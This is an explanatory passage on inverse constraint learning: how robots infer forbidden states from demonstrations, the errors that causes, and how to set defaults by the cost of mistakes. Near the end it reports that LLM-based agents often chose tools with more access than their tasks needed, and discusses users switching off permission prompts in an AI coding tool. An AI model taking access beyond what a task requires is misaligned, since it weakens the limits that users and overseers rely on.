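G is the expected true reward of a robot that follows the written reward in training, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there whether lava carried a large penalty, no penalty or a large bonus. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass but stays uncertain about lava.

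Uncertainty about the reward for entering lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out. Suppose a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward.

Lava covered 5% of the cells in the test grids, whereas the training grids had only dirt and grass around the target. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when they identified the ground with a classifier that had been trained only on the three familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target.

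This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If gold was also missing from training, the robot has no way to tell whether it is worth −10, 0 or +10, so it avoids the gold as well. For unfamiliar terrain, this comes close to the demonstrated-only rule and over-restricts in the same way. Avoiding the unfamiliar doesn't always work, either. SafeQIL still committed violations on all four of its tasks.

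How the designer defines caution also matters. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance. If the robot knew the gold was worth between 50 and 100, a low-variance rule might still avoid it, while a worst-case rule would collect it.

### How planning exploits the gaps

A planner searches for the best permitted route, so it tends to find places where a constraint wrongly permits a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues show this in maze experiments that run the same planner with the true constraint and with learned ones. The table lists the share of time spent in forbidden areas, then the total reward (less negative is better).

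| Maze | True constraint | Learned by ICSDICE | Learned by Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% / −58.2 | 17.4% / −45.8 | 4.2% / −55.6 |
| Wide | 3.2% / −70.2 | 20.0% / −63.4 | 8.5% / −68.5 |
| Disk | 0% / −48.5 | 14.0% / −47.1 | 8.0% / −48.3 |
| Zigzag | 6.0% / −68.3 | 20.9% / −56.4 | 9.3% / −62.4 |

In every maze, both learned constraints led to more violations and more reward than the true one. Much of the extra reward probably came from crossing forbidden areas. A designer who doesn't know the true constraint would see only the reward, and could easily mistake the worst constraint for the best.

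### Misjudging what the demonstrator wanted

So far we have assumed that the learner knows what the demonstrator wanted. If the learner is wrong about this, it looks for evidence of avoidance in the wrong place.

Suppose a different driver chooses routes for the scenery. Route A is open but runs through an industrial estate, while D follows the coast but has a closed bridge. The learner assumes that the driver wants to save time, so it bans A because the driver passed up the faster route. It permits D because a driver saving time would avoid an hour-long route anyway. Both conclusions are wrong, although a learner given the driver's actual preference for scenery would have found strong evidence against D in the same recordings.

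The learner's conclusions also depend on how rational it assumes the commuter is. Suppose the learner watching the original commuter knows that A is closed and C is open, and starts with a 10% belief that D is closed. With the noise level used so far, ten trips on B raise that belief to 11%. If the learner divides all the rewards by ten, which treats the commuter as almost random, the same trips raise it to 69%. If it multiplies them by five, which treats the commuter as more consistent, the belief stays at 10%. A learner that overrates the commuter's consistency therefore ignores real evidence about D, and one that underrates it treats the trips as stronger evidence than they are.

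A learner can instead treat the demonstrator's aims as uncertain. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, search for every combination of aim and constraint that could explain the recordings. Their program labels a state safe or unsafe if all the combinations agree, and unsure if they don't.

They show that the method can fail when the range of possible aims is too wide. In one example, two unknown weights describe how the demonstrator values movement in each direction, and either weight may be negative. The demonstrator might then prefer long paths, which would explain a detour without any obstacle, so the method learns nothing. Another version has 20 unknown weights, but all are positive, so every possible demonstrator prefers short paths and the method recovers the obstacle exactly. The result depends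 on whether some possible aim could explain the detour without an obstacle, rather than on how many aims are possible.

When no route to the goal stays within the states known to be safe, Chou and colleagues plan one that avoids only the states known to be unsafe, and call it "not definitely unsafe". This fallback permits the same kind of unneeded state as the smallest-constraint rule, but the designer at least knows that the plan carries a risk.

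Suboptimal demonstrations can also lead a learner to misplace a boundary. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that must not go more than 3 units behind the origin, where the learner knew everything about the constraint except the limit. For a four-legged robot, their method estimated the limit at 2.05 units, which is too strict, and they link this error to demonstrations that poorly fit the conditions for optimality. ICSDICE estimated it at 3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit into the forbidden area. For a two-legged runner, ICSDICE's estimate was too strict, at 1.23 units.

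### A broad hazard behind a narrow ban

A learner can detect a hazard and still underestimate its size. In an extreme example from Chou and colleagues, two demonstrated paths bend around a box-shaped obstacle. They assume only that no small change would improve either path, because a person can find such a path more easily than the best one overall. Both bends could then be explained by a line with no thickness that touches the middle of each path, since neither path could straighten slightly without crossing it. Their method therefore can't guarantee that any area is unsafe.

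If the obstacle is a pond, a learner that minimises the forbidden area would ban only a line along one bank. An agent that starts a few metres to one side can walk past the end of the line and into the water.

If the learner assumes that each demonstrated path is the shortest safe path overall, it can infer from the shorter paths through the box that a solid region is forbidden. But if the demonstrator overlooked a shorter safe path, the learner may put its box in the wrong place.

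An accurate ban can still be too thin to stop a faster robot. Chou and colleagues proved in earlier work that a learner can be certain only about an outer shell of the hazard, as thick as the demonstrator's longest step. Suppose the demonstrator moves at most half a metre per step, so the learner bans only the outer half metre of a pit. A robot that moves 1.5 metres per step could then step over the banned shell and land inside the pit, on ground the learner still permits.

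### When the new agent has different brakes

The faster robot's problem is one case of a more general result by Qadri and colleagues. In their example of a driver crossing a forest, the *failure set* is the trees. The *backward reachable tube* is the trees plus every state from which a crash is unavoidable.

They argue that demonstrations can't separate the two sets because both constraints permit exactly the same policies. A driver who never hits a tree must also stay out of the tube, since a crash is certain from inside it. Staying out of the tube also rules out hitting a tree, because the trees are part of the tube.

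Constraint learning tends to recover the tube because of how the learner compares itself with the expert. In the version that Qadri and colleagues analyse, a classifier learns to tell the states that an unconstrained learner visits from those that the expert visits. The best possible score for a state s is

log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit s. The learner goes everywhere and the expert goes everywhere except the tube, so the score is infinite only there. Qadri and colleagues note that such complete coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and that combining many tasks makes it easier.

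Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1 in a wind of up to 0.6 in each direction. Both cars had a basic forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9 and back away from the obstacle against the wind. The other could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at 0.1, and the wind could push it into the obstacle. They collected about 200 demonstrations from each car, with different starts and goals. They then compared the learned constraint with a tube that they calculated numerically.

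The learned region for the agile car closely resembled the obstacle, while the region for the other car was visibly larger, like its tube. This is fairly convincing for one simple system, although the match was imperfect. Qadri and colleagues attributed the mismatch to limited coverage. The result may also explain why other researchers believed they were recovering the true hazard, since many of them tested agile robots, for which the hazard and the tube are almost the same.

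What happens to a new vehicle depends on its brakes and on how it uses the learned constraint. Suppose the demonstrator's car brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The learned constraint forbids travelling at that speed within 25 metres of a wall. The table compares a vehicle that only checks whether its current state is forbidden with one that also plans ahead using its own braking ability.

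| New vehicle's braking | Distance it needs | Checks only its current state | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | Stops safely but brakes 5 m early | Stops safely but brakes 5 m early |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops just in time | Stops just in time |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Hits the wall at about 12 m/s | Starts braking at 40 m and stops |

Planning helps only if the plan extends far enough ahead. The vehicle with the weakest brakes takes four seconds to stop, so with a two-second plan it would detect the wall too late to stop before hitting it.

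If a weaker robot can do only some of what a stronger one can, it cannot avoid failure from any state where the stronger robot cannot, so staying out of those states does not make it overcautious. In the last row of the table, for example, the vehicle starts braking exactly when it would have to anyway. Qadri and colleagues say that a weak robot will be overcautious if it plans around a constraint learned from a moderately agile one, but that does not follow in this case.

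One proposed remedy is to learn a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. Ideally, this removes the effect of each vehicle's brakes and keeps the trees forbidden. But it also drops any hazard that even one learner missed. If each of three learners independently detects a hazard 90% of the time, the combined constraint includes it only 73% of the time.

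### Choosing how confident to be

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this overconfidence by letting the user set a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It can also indicate when there are too few demonstrations to do this.

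A neural network produces a Beta distribution over the probability that each trajectory is safe, much as Liu and colleagues' variational method does for single steps. At 90% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues score the trajectory by the value that the true probability should exceed nine times out of ten, rather than by the distribution's average.

The network compares the new trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison adds at most one point of evidence that the trajectory is safe and at most one point that it is unsafe. The table shows the scores when there is no evidence that the trajectory is unsafe.

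| Points of evidence for safety | Average score | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A trajectory that resembles no demonstration scores only 0.10, so the method nearly forbids it. The smallest-constraint rule has the opposite default for unneeded states. The method assumes that a trajectory is probably safe if it resembles the demonstrations, and that the network can measure resemblance for behaviour that nobody has tried. Training doesn't test the second assumption on routes that neither the demonstrators nor the learner uses, so the scores for those routes depend on how the network generalises, as they did with the size penalty.

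Repeated recordings could also create false confidence. Suppose 150 trips on B each slightly resemble route D and add a tenth of a point. The resulting 15 points give D a score of 0.87, even though no one has ever crossed its bridge.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the five robot tasks and two motorway tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, violations on the robot tasks fell below 30% during training except on the pendulum task, where every method performed poorly. The method also achieved higher reward than the other methods. On the walker task, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward, so users can adjust the agent's caution through this setting.

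A constraint with many gaps can still produce few violations if the task never leads the agent towards them, so these results don't show that the learned constraints were at least as strict as the true ones 70% of the time. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a known reward and infallible experts, and that it can't guarantee zero violations.

The check for too few demonstrations has a similar weakness. The user sets a target reward and collects more demonstrations if the trained agent falls short of it at the chosen confidence. For the walker at 80% confidence, higher targets required more demonstrations, as they should. But the check measures only reward on the current task. The commuter's agent could pass it by driving B and earning as much as the driver does, and the check would never fail because of D, however many more trips on B the user collected.

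## Evidence that separates dangerous states from unvisited ones

Ordinary commutes will never show whether D's bridge is closed, but a different errand might. Suppose the driver sometimes earns extra points for dropping off a parcel on one route. The bridges on A and D are still closed, and C is still open. The table gives the reward for each route and the driver's choice.

| Errand | A | B | C | D | Driver takes |
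|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute only | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | B |
| Parcel on C, worth 2.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −6 | C |
| Parcel on D, worth 5.5 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −0.5 | B |

The errand with a parcel on C demonstrates that route, which was previously unneeded, so both rules now permit it. D was avoided even when there was a parcel on it, so both rules now forbid it. With recordings of all three errands, the two rules correctly classify every route the same way.

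This works quickly even if the driver's choices are noisy. Under the noise model used so far, a driver who was free to use D would take it on 77% of the trips with a parcel there. If the driver doesn't take D on four such trips, the belief that its bridge is closed rises from 10% to 97%. Ten ordinary commutes raised the same belief only to 11%.

### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues build their method on demonstrations of this kind. They assume that each task has its own known reward, while the dynamics and the constraint stay the same. Their game between a policy player and a constraint player then has one policy player for each task, but still only one constraint player. It chooses the cost function c that makes this sum over tasks as large as possible:

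Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

Here πₖ is the learner's policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the expert's. In each round, every policy player looks for the best way to do its task under the current constraint. The constraint player then updates c using the trajectories from all the tasks, and may choose only constraints that every expert obeys.

Pooling tasks can prevent a mistaken ban that one task alone would produce. Suppose the learner has the entropy bonus from the earlier example, and the pool contains 100 ordinary commutes and 100 trips with a parcel on C. Without constraints, the learner would take C on about 9 of the commutes and 55 of the parcel trips. Given only the commutes, the constraint player would forbid C, because the expert never uses it there. But the expert takes C on all 100 parcel trips, so in the pool a penalty on C would fall more heavily on the expert than on the learner, and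 C stays allowed. The constraint player still forbids A, because the learner takes it about 99 times and the expert never does.

It also forbids D, which the learner would take less than once in the 200 trips. That ban happens to be correct, but no errand in this pool has tested it.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint up to scale. A policy's total cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's cost multiplied by how often the policy takes it. An expert whose total cost equals the budget therefore gives one equation in the unknown costs. Their lemma requires as many distinct, optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs. None may be a mixture of the others, and each must be one that could earn a higher reward if the constraint were removed. A grid with 81 cells and eight moves would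 need 648 such experts.

The lemma also requires each expert's policy to lie strictly inside the set of possible policies, which means taking every available action in every reachable state at least occasionally. A safe expert can do that under a cost limit, where a little speeding is acceptable, but not under a hard constraint. For hard constraints, the condition therefore assumes that the unvisited states causing the problem don't exist. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong a goal.

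Their weaker guarantee concerns new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. If the learner has seen enough tasks, then with high probability at least one of the constraints found during training leads to policies that are almost as safe as the expert's and earn almost as much, on average over new tasks. The number of tasks K must satisfy

K ≥ O((2T)² log(|F|/δ) / ε²)

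where T is the number of steps in a task, |F| is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and ε is the acceptable error in a task's total cost. Take costs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 per step and a 5% chance of failure. With the constants in the proof, 1,000 candidates then call for about 2,100 tasks, and a million candidates for about 3,500. A large library of candidates is therefore fairly cheap, but precision is expensive, since halving the error quadruples the number of tasks.

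For this guarantee, the experts need only be safe on average, not optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidates. The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks. If one new task in 1,000 sends the van over a closed bridge, the average barely changes, even though the van drives onto the bridge every time that task comes up.

### Recovering a maze from ten tasks

One task can be enough when the designer knows which quantity the constraint concerns. Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit in one experiment and a sloping boundary in another. They gave the constraint learner only the robot's speed in the first experiment and only its position in the second, and it recovered both limits almost exactly within ten rounds. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned limits were no longer exact, but the resulting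 policy was as safe as the noisy expert and earned more reward.

They then put the robot in a maze, where one task isn't enough. The robot could walk through the walls, but it was penalized one point for each step inside one. It started from the top left or the bottom left, and each of the ten tasks had its goal in a different cell of the right-hand column. The experts knew where the walls were, but the learner had only the goals and recordings of the experts.

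A network trained on a single task learned nonexistent walls that would have kept the robot from completing more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their scores also failed, whether Kim and colleagues took the average or the highest score for each cell. This could happen if, for example, only two experts use a passage, since the other eight networks may all have learned to forbid it. The average score would then be about 0.8 and the highest 1, both well above the cut-off of 0.5, so either method would put a wall across a passage that two experts used safely.

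A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The learner matched the experts' reward and safety on every task after one round, but the map of the walls appeared only after several more.

This experiment is the best direct evidence that varied tasks reduce false bans, although the setting was favourable. The goals filled one side of a small maze, so the safe routes to them probably covered much of the maze. A town has many more places that no errand passes through.

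Covering those places also takes a lot of computing because the method has to train a new policy for each task, so Qadri and colleagues stopped at about 200 tasks in their two-car experiment. Complete coverage would make the demonstrated-only rule correct, but it might not be enough for the smallest-constraint rule, which would still permit a dangerous state that no task gave anyone a reason to enter.

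### What the evidence adds to a safety filter

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) measure how much this kind of evidence improves on the demonstrated-only rule. Instead of a reward, their learner has a reference controller, a program that steers toward the goal and ignores safety. They assume the demonstrator follows the same controller except where safety requires a different action.

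Yang and Sibai train a network to distinguish the demonstrator's states from the states the learner visits when it follows the controller under the current constraint. They use the network to label new simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, then train a control barrier function on the labels. One of the rival methods, ROCBF, has no reference controller and labels the outer edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the share that reached the goal.

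| Simulated task | Edge of the data (ROCBF) | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at a fixed speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The difference is clearest on the point robot, where neither filter allowed a collision, but the filter based on the edge of the data let the robot reach its goal in fewer than one run in ten. Knowing where the demonstrator departed from the controller removed most of that over-restriction. On the quadrotor, the learned labels were much worse than the true ones. Part of that gap came from a shortcut Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Removing the shortcut reduced failures to 9.3% and raised successes to 87.6%.

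The results depend heavily on the score at which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai chose this cut-off separately for each task, with values from 0.3 to 0.6. The method also forbids too much if the demonstrator departs from what the controller would do for a harmless reason, such as getting a better view.

The learned boundary was accurate around the obstacle, but further away, where demonstrations were sparse, the network still labelled open ground as unsafe. The new evidence corrected the constraint only where the controller and the demonstrator had conflicted.

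### When the learner cannot practise

The methods described so far let the learner try things, usually in a simulator, to discover what the expert gave up. Without a good simulator, the learner would have to drive onto the real bridge. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, which avoids this by learning a constraint from a fixed set of recordings.

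Besides the expert's recordings, ICSDICE needs recordings of other agents, with the reward for each step but no labels for violations. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, it applies the better-trajectory inference to whole patterns of behaviour. It estimates patterns that earn more reward than the expert's, which Quan and colleagues call *superior distributions*. In each one, it puts a cost on at least one state-action pair that the expert never uses. It also encourages sparse costs, so that most pairs have none.

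A penalty keeps these estimated patterns close to the recorded behaviour, because the learner cannot check behaviour that wasn't recorded. ICSDICE therefore needs recordings of someone driving through A to learn that it is closed. If a firm already has records of reckless drivers, it may as well use them. Otherwise it would have to collect the kind of data that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

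### Learning a constraint from safe recordings alone

Zhang and colleagues replace those recordings with imagined trajectories, the altered versions of the expert's behaviour described earlier. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, combines these with evidence from the expert's own steps.

This second kind uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard result about the best permitted choice in an optimisation problem. Suppose a driver would gain by going faster but always holds 50 km/h. Without a constraint, the best speed would be one at which a slight change gained nothing. Here a slight increase would gain something, so a constraint must be holding the driver back, and its edge must be at 50 km/h. Leaving out the dynamics, the conditions are

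∇r = λ∇c, with c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

The function c is negative where the agent may go and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. The gradient ∇r gives the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and λ measures how strongly the constraint counteracts this gradient. The condition λc = 0 means that the constraint has an effect only at the edge. The full version adds a term for the dynamics, because changing speed also changes where the car will be next.

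A neural network represents c, and training penalises it for breaking these conditions on the expert's steps. Zhang and colleagues check each step separately. When they checked whole trajectories instead, training failed numerically on two robots and the reward fell sharply on the others.

They also add an *activity* term, which penalises values of c far from zero on the expert's steps. It stops the network from placing every expert step deep inside the permitted region. The term makes the constraint forbid more, unlike a penalty on the constraint's size. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from a simplified version of the method, the learned constraint permitted more on all five robot tasks. On the hopper task, the share of steps it permitted rose from 9% to 45%.

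To create the imagined trajectories, the program samples 24-step stretches from the expert's recordings and makes 64 randomly altered versions of each. Zhang and colleagues checked the versions it selected against the true constraints, which the learner never saw, and found that at least 92% violated them on every task. The length of the stretch mattered on some tasks. On the half-cheetah task, which forbids going too far backwards, none of the selected versions broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% were in the forbidden area by the last.

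Zhang and colleagues also trained the constraint with each kind of evidence alone. The table gives the share of steps that each constraint permits in a separate set of recordings.

| Robot task | True constraint | Imagined trajectories only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint movement | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
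| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

Used alone, each kind of evidence led to an error also seen with the two rules. With only the imagined trajectories, the learner had examples of what to forbid and none of what to allow, so it forbade everything. A half-cheetah trained under that constraint committed no violations but earned almost no reward. With only the KKT conditions, the learner was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two brought the learned constraint much closer to the true one, though it was always too strict.

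A method can forbid about the right amount and still forbid the wrong things. If we pick one forbidden and one permitted step at random, the full method gives the forbidden step the worse score 99% of the time on the half-cheetah task. On the hopper task and the ant task with limits on joint movement, it does so only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The earlier maze results have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the overlap between learned and true constraints by counting the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method. Their method's greater overlap therefore shows that it located the danger better than ICSDICE did, but not whether either method could determine how much of the map to forbid.

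In a more practical comparison, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints committed fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's on all five robot tasks. The largest improvement was on the ant task with a speed limit, where violations fell from 88 to 3 per 1,000 steps. The smallest was on the half-cheetah task, where they fell from 83 to 54. Reward was higher on two tasks and lower on the other three. This is a strong result, because Counterfactual KKT learned its constraints only from 50,000 steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps that could include violations. However, Zhang and colleagues did use those extra recordings to train the final policies, after filtering out the steps that the learned constraint forbade.

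The method also depends on knowing the reward accurately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations on the half-cheetah task rose from 54 to 134. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations to 51, but this fix requires knowing the slope, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward won't have.

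### States that no task makes attractive

Suppose the town has a fifth route, E, which runs past an old quarry and takes two hours. It is worth −12, and no errand goes that way. We can learn almost nothing about whether E is dangerous from the fact that the driver never takes it, and none of these methods changes that.

In the multi-task game, neither the experts nor a learner that only maximises reward uses E, so a cost on E doesn't change the sum. If an entropy bonus occasionally sends the learner there, the constraint player forbids E only because no expert went there. Counterfactual KKT discards any imagined trip past the quarry because it would earn less than the expert's, and the KKT conditions can identify only constraints that actually limited the driver. ICSDICE would learn nothing even from a recording of a van falling into the quarry. The recording has no violation label, and the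 trip's lower reward is enough to explain why the expert didn't take it, without assuming that any step was forbidden.

Kim and colleagues argue that a learner doesn't need to know the constraint everywhere. If its tasks give it a reason to visit only certain states, it can be safe without knowing about the rest. This is reasonable for a robot that will do the same range of jobs for years and rarely strays from its path. It is no longer reasonable once the firm gains a customer at the quarry, because the robot then has a reason to visit states it hasn't learned about.

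A designer can also create a task to test a particular state. A parcel on E worth more than 10 points would make E the best route, so the driver would take it unless they had a clear reason not to. But the driver has to know whether the road is safe, and the designer has to think of testing E in the first place, which is hard when a state consists of a hundred joint angles and speeds.

People's rankings of demonstrations are another source of evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Dimitris Papadimitriou and Daniel Brown that learns constraints from them. A low ranking for a trip past the quarry could count against E even though the trip earned little reward. Someone would still have to record that trip before anyone could rank it.

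## Setting the default by the cost of each mistake

When the new customer at the quarry places an order, the firm has to decide whether its van may take route E, even though the recordings contain almost no evidence about that road. The firm loses a delivery if it forbids a safe road, and may lose the van if it permits a dangerous one. The better default depends on how likely the road is to be dangerous and how much each mistake would cost.

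### The break-even probability

Suppose that entering a state gains g points if it is safe and loses L points if it is dangerous, while staying out gains nothing. If p is the probability of danger, entering pays on average when (1 − p)g is greater than pL, which means

p < g / (g + L)

If entering a safe state gains 1 and entering an unsafe one loses 50, the agent breaks even when the chance that the state is unsafe is 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore stay out of a state that is 97% likely to be safe, because the 3% risk is above that threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general threshold for decisions with two kinds of error and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true.

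The cost of a mistake may differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses all of it if the payment is fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when the chance exceeds about 2%.

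The demonstrated-only rule forbids any undemonstrated state, however small p is, as if the loss were unlimited. The smallest-constraint rule acts as if p were zero for any state that doesn't have to be forbidden to explain the demonstrations, so it permits that state no matter how large the loss would be.

### Applying the threshold to the four routes

Suppose the commuter who always drives route B later has an errand that would make each other route 1 point better than B. Each of these other routes starts with a 10% chance of being forbidden. The table applies Bayes' rule to one route at a time after four trips on B, holding the status of the other routes fixed.

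| Route | Assumed status of the others | Chance of skipping it on one trip if it were open | Probability that it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C and D allowed | 34% | 90% |
| C | A and D banned | 73% | 28% |
| D | A banned, C allowed | 98.7% | 10.5% |

*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* likewise considers one suspected constraint at a time, because there are soon too many combinations to compute. Three routes have only eight combinations, and averaging over all of them gives 91%, 26% and 10.5%, so considering one constraint at a time makes little difference here.

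With a loss of 50, the learner forbids all three routes, including C, which is open. It would have done the same before seeing any trips, because the 10% prior is already above the 2% threshold. Trips that miss a route can only raise the probability that it is forbidden, so the learner will permit C only once somebody drives it, just as it would under the demonstrated-only rule.

Other priors and losses give different answers:

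| Loss on a dangerous route | Break-even probability | Forbidden with a 10% prior | Forbidden with a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | None |
| 5 | 17% | A, C | A |
| 50 | 2% | A, C, D | A, C |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | A, C, D | A, C, D |

The four trips barely change the probability that the bridge on D is closed, so whether the learner forbids D depends on the prior and the loss. With a 10% prior, a closed bridge would become as likely as an open one only after about 165 trips on B, even if the driver chose afresh every morning. In the earlier errand, the parcel on D made that route 1.5 points better than B, so taking D is worth the risk only if the loss from a closed bridge is less than about 13 points.

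The prior has to come from somewhere else, such as a count of closed roads in similar towns. Elkan proves a formula that converts a probability calculated with one base rate into the probability for another, so a designer who moves the learner to a town with fewer closures doesn't have to repeat the inference. For C, changing the prior from 10% to 1% lowers the calculated probability from 28% to 3.4%.

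### Why security engineers refuse by default

Designers of computer systems face the same choice when nobody has said whether a user may open a file. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that included *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system denies access unless someone has granted it. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci reprints their argument that mistakes in a list of permissions tend to wrongly refuse access, which people soon notice, while mistakes in a list of exclusions tend to wrongly allow it, which normal use may never reveal.

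Detecting a wrong refusal quickly reduces the loss it causes. Suppose a van could use a safe road once a day for 100 days, gaining 1 point each time, but would lose 50 points on its first trip down a dangerous road and then stop using it. If nobody corrects a wrong refusal, the firm loses 100 points, so it should permit the road whenever the probability of danger is below 67%. If the driver complains and somebody inspects the road after two days, the firm loses only 2 points, so it should permit the road only when that probability is below about 4%.

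A learned constraint may not get this benefit. A person who finds a door locked usually complains, but a route planner picks another road. A wrong ban on C could add a few minutes to every errand for years without anyone finding out.

Good evidence supports the other half of the argument, that wrong permissions persist. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In another survey it cites, 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Excess access persists because most holders never use it, but a new holder might. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 software agents built on language models chose a tool with more access than the task required in over 30% of cases.

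Massacci objects that the 1975 argument assumes a refusal leaves people no worse off. That assumption is reasonable for reading files but not for controlling machines. When an attack cut off the internet connection of a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, the heaters rebooted repeatedly to restore it, and eventually the heating shut down. After a freezing week, the fix was to disconnect the system by hand. Software that refused manual control would have made things worse. If wrongly refusing control loses 200 points and wrongly granting it loses 50, the system should grant control unless the probability of harm exceeds 80%.

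Users can also respond to a strict safeguard by switching it off. Claude Code is an AI programming tool that traditionally asks permission before running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Most of those requests probably concerned safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but the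 decline within sessions suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive.

A designer should therefore count the protection that remains after users have reacted. Suppose a strict filter stops 99% of dangerous actions when it is on, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, the filter stops only about 74% of them. A looser filter would stop about 86% if it caught 90% when on and users switched it off in 5% of sessions.

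### Treatments between a ban and a permission

A *graded penalty* lowers a risky option's score instead of ruling the option out. The natural penalty is the expected loss, pL. With a loss of 50, it is about 45 points for A, 14 for C and 5 for D. An agent would avoid D when it is 1.5 points better than B, but take it when it is 8 points better. Unlike the penalties in pessimistic offline learning, this one is highest for A, the route the commuter most conspicuously passed up.

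The designer needs a probability for each state and a loss in the same units as the reward. People's rankings of demonstrations can supply some of this information. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use such rankings to infer constraints of varying severity.

If the designer cannot put a number on the harm, a *risk limit* may be easier to set. The agent then takes the lowest-cost plan that is, say, at least 95% likely to be safe. Chou and colleagues plan this way, using a probability distribution over all the constraints that could explain the demonstrations. Another version of their planner minimises a plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. A plan with a cost of 10 and an 80% chance of being safe scores 12.5, so the planner prefers it to a certainly safe plan with a cost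 of 13. If attempts are independent, this ratio is the average total cost of trying until one succeeds, so it makes sense only when the robot can survive a failure and try again.

Chou and colleagues compared their planners with both extremes in simulation. In one test, a drone carrying a payload of unknown weight had to fly around obstacles of uncertain size. Their planner broke 0.54 constraints on average, while one that avoided only the definitely unsafe states broke 9.10. In a maze, their method reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, against 6.29 for a planner that kept to states guaranteed to be safe. These gains are large, but the tests favoured their method because the true constraints were drawn from the same distribution that the planner assumed, and a planner with a poor prior would do worse.

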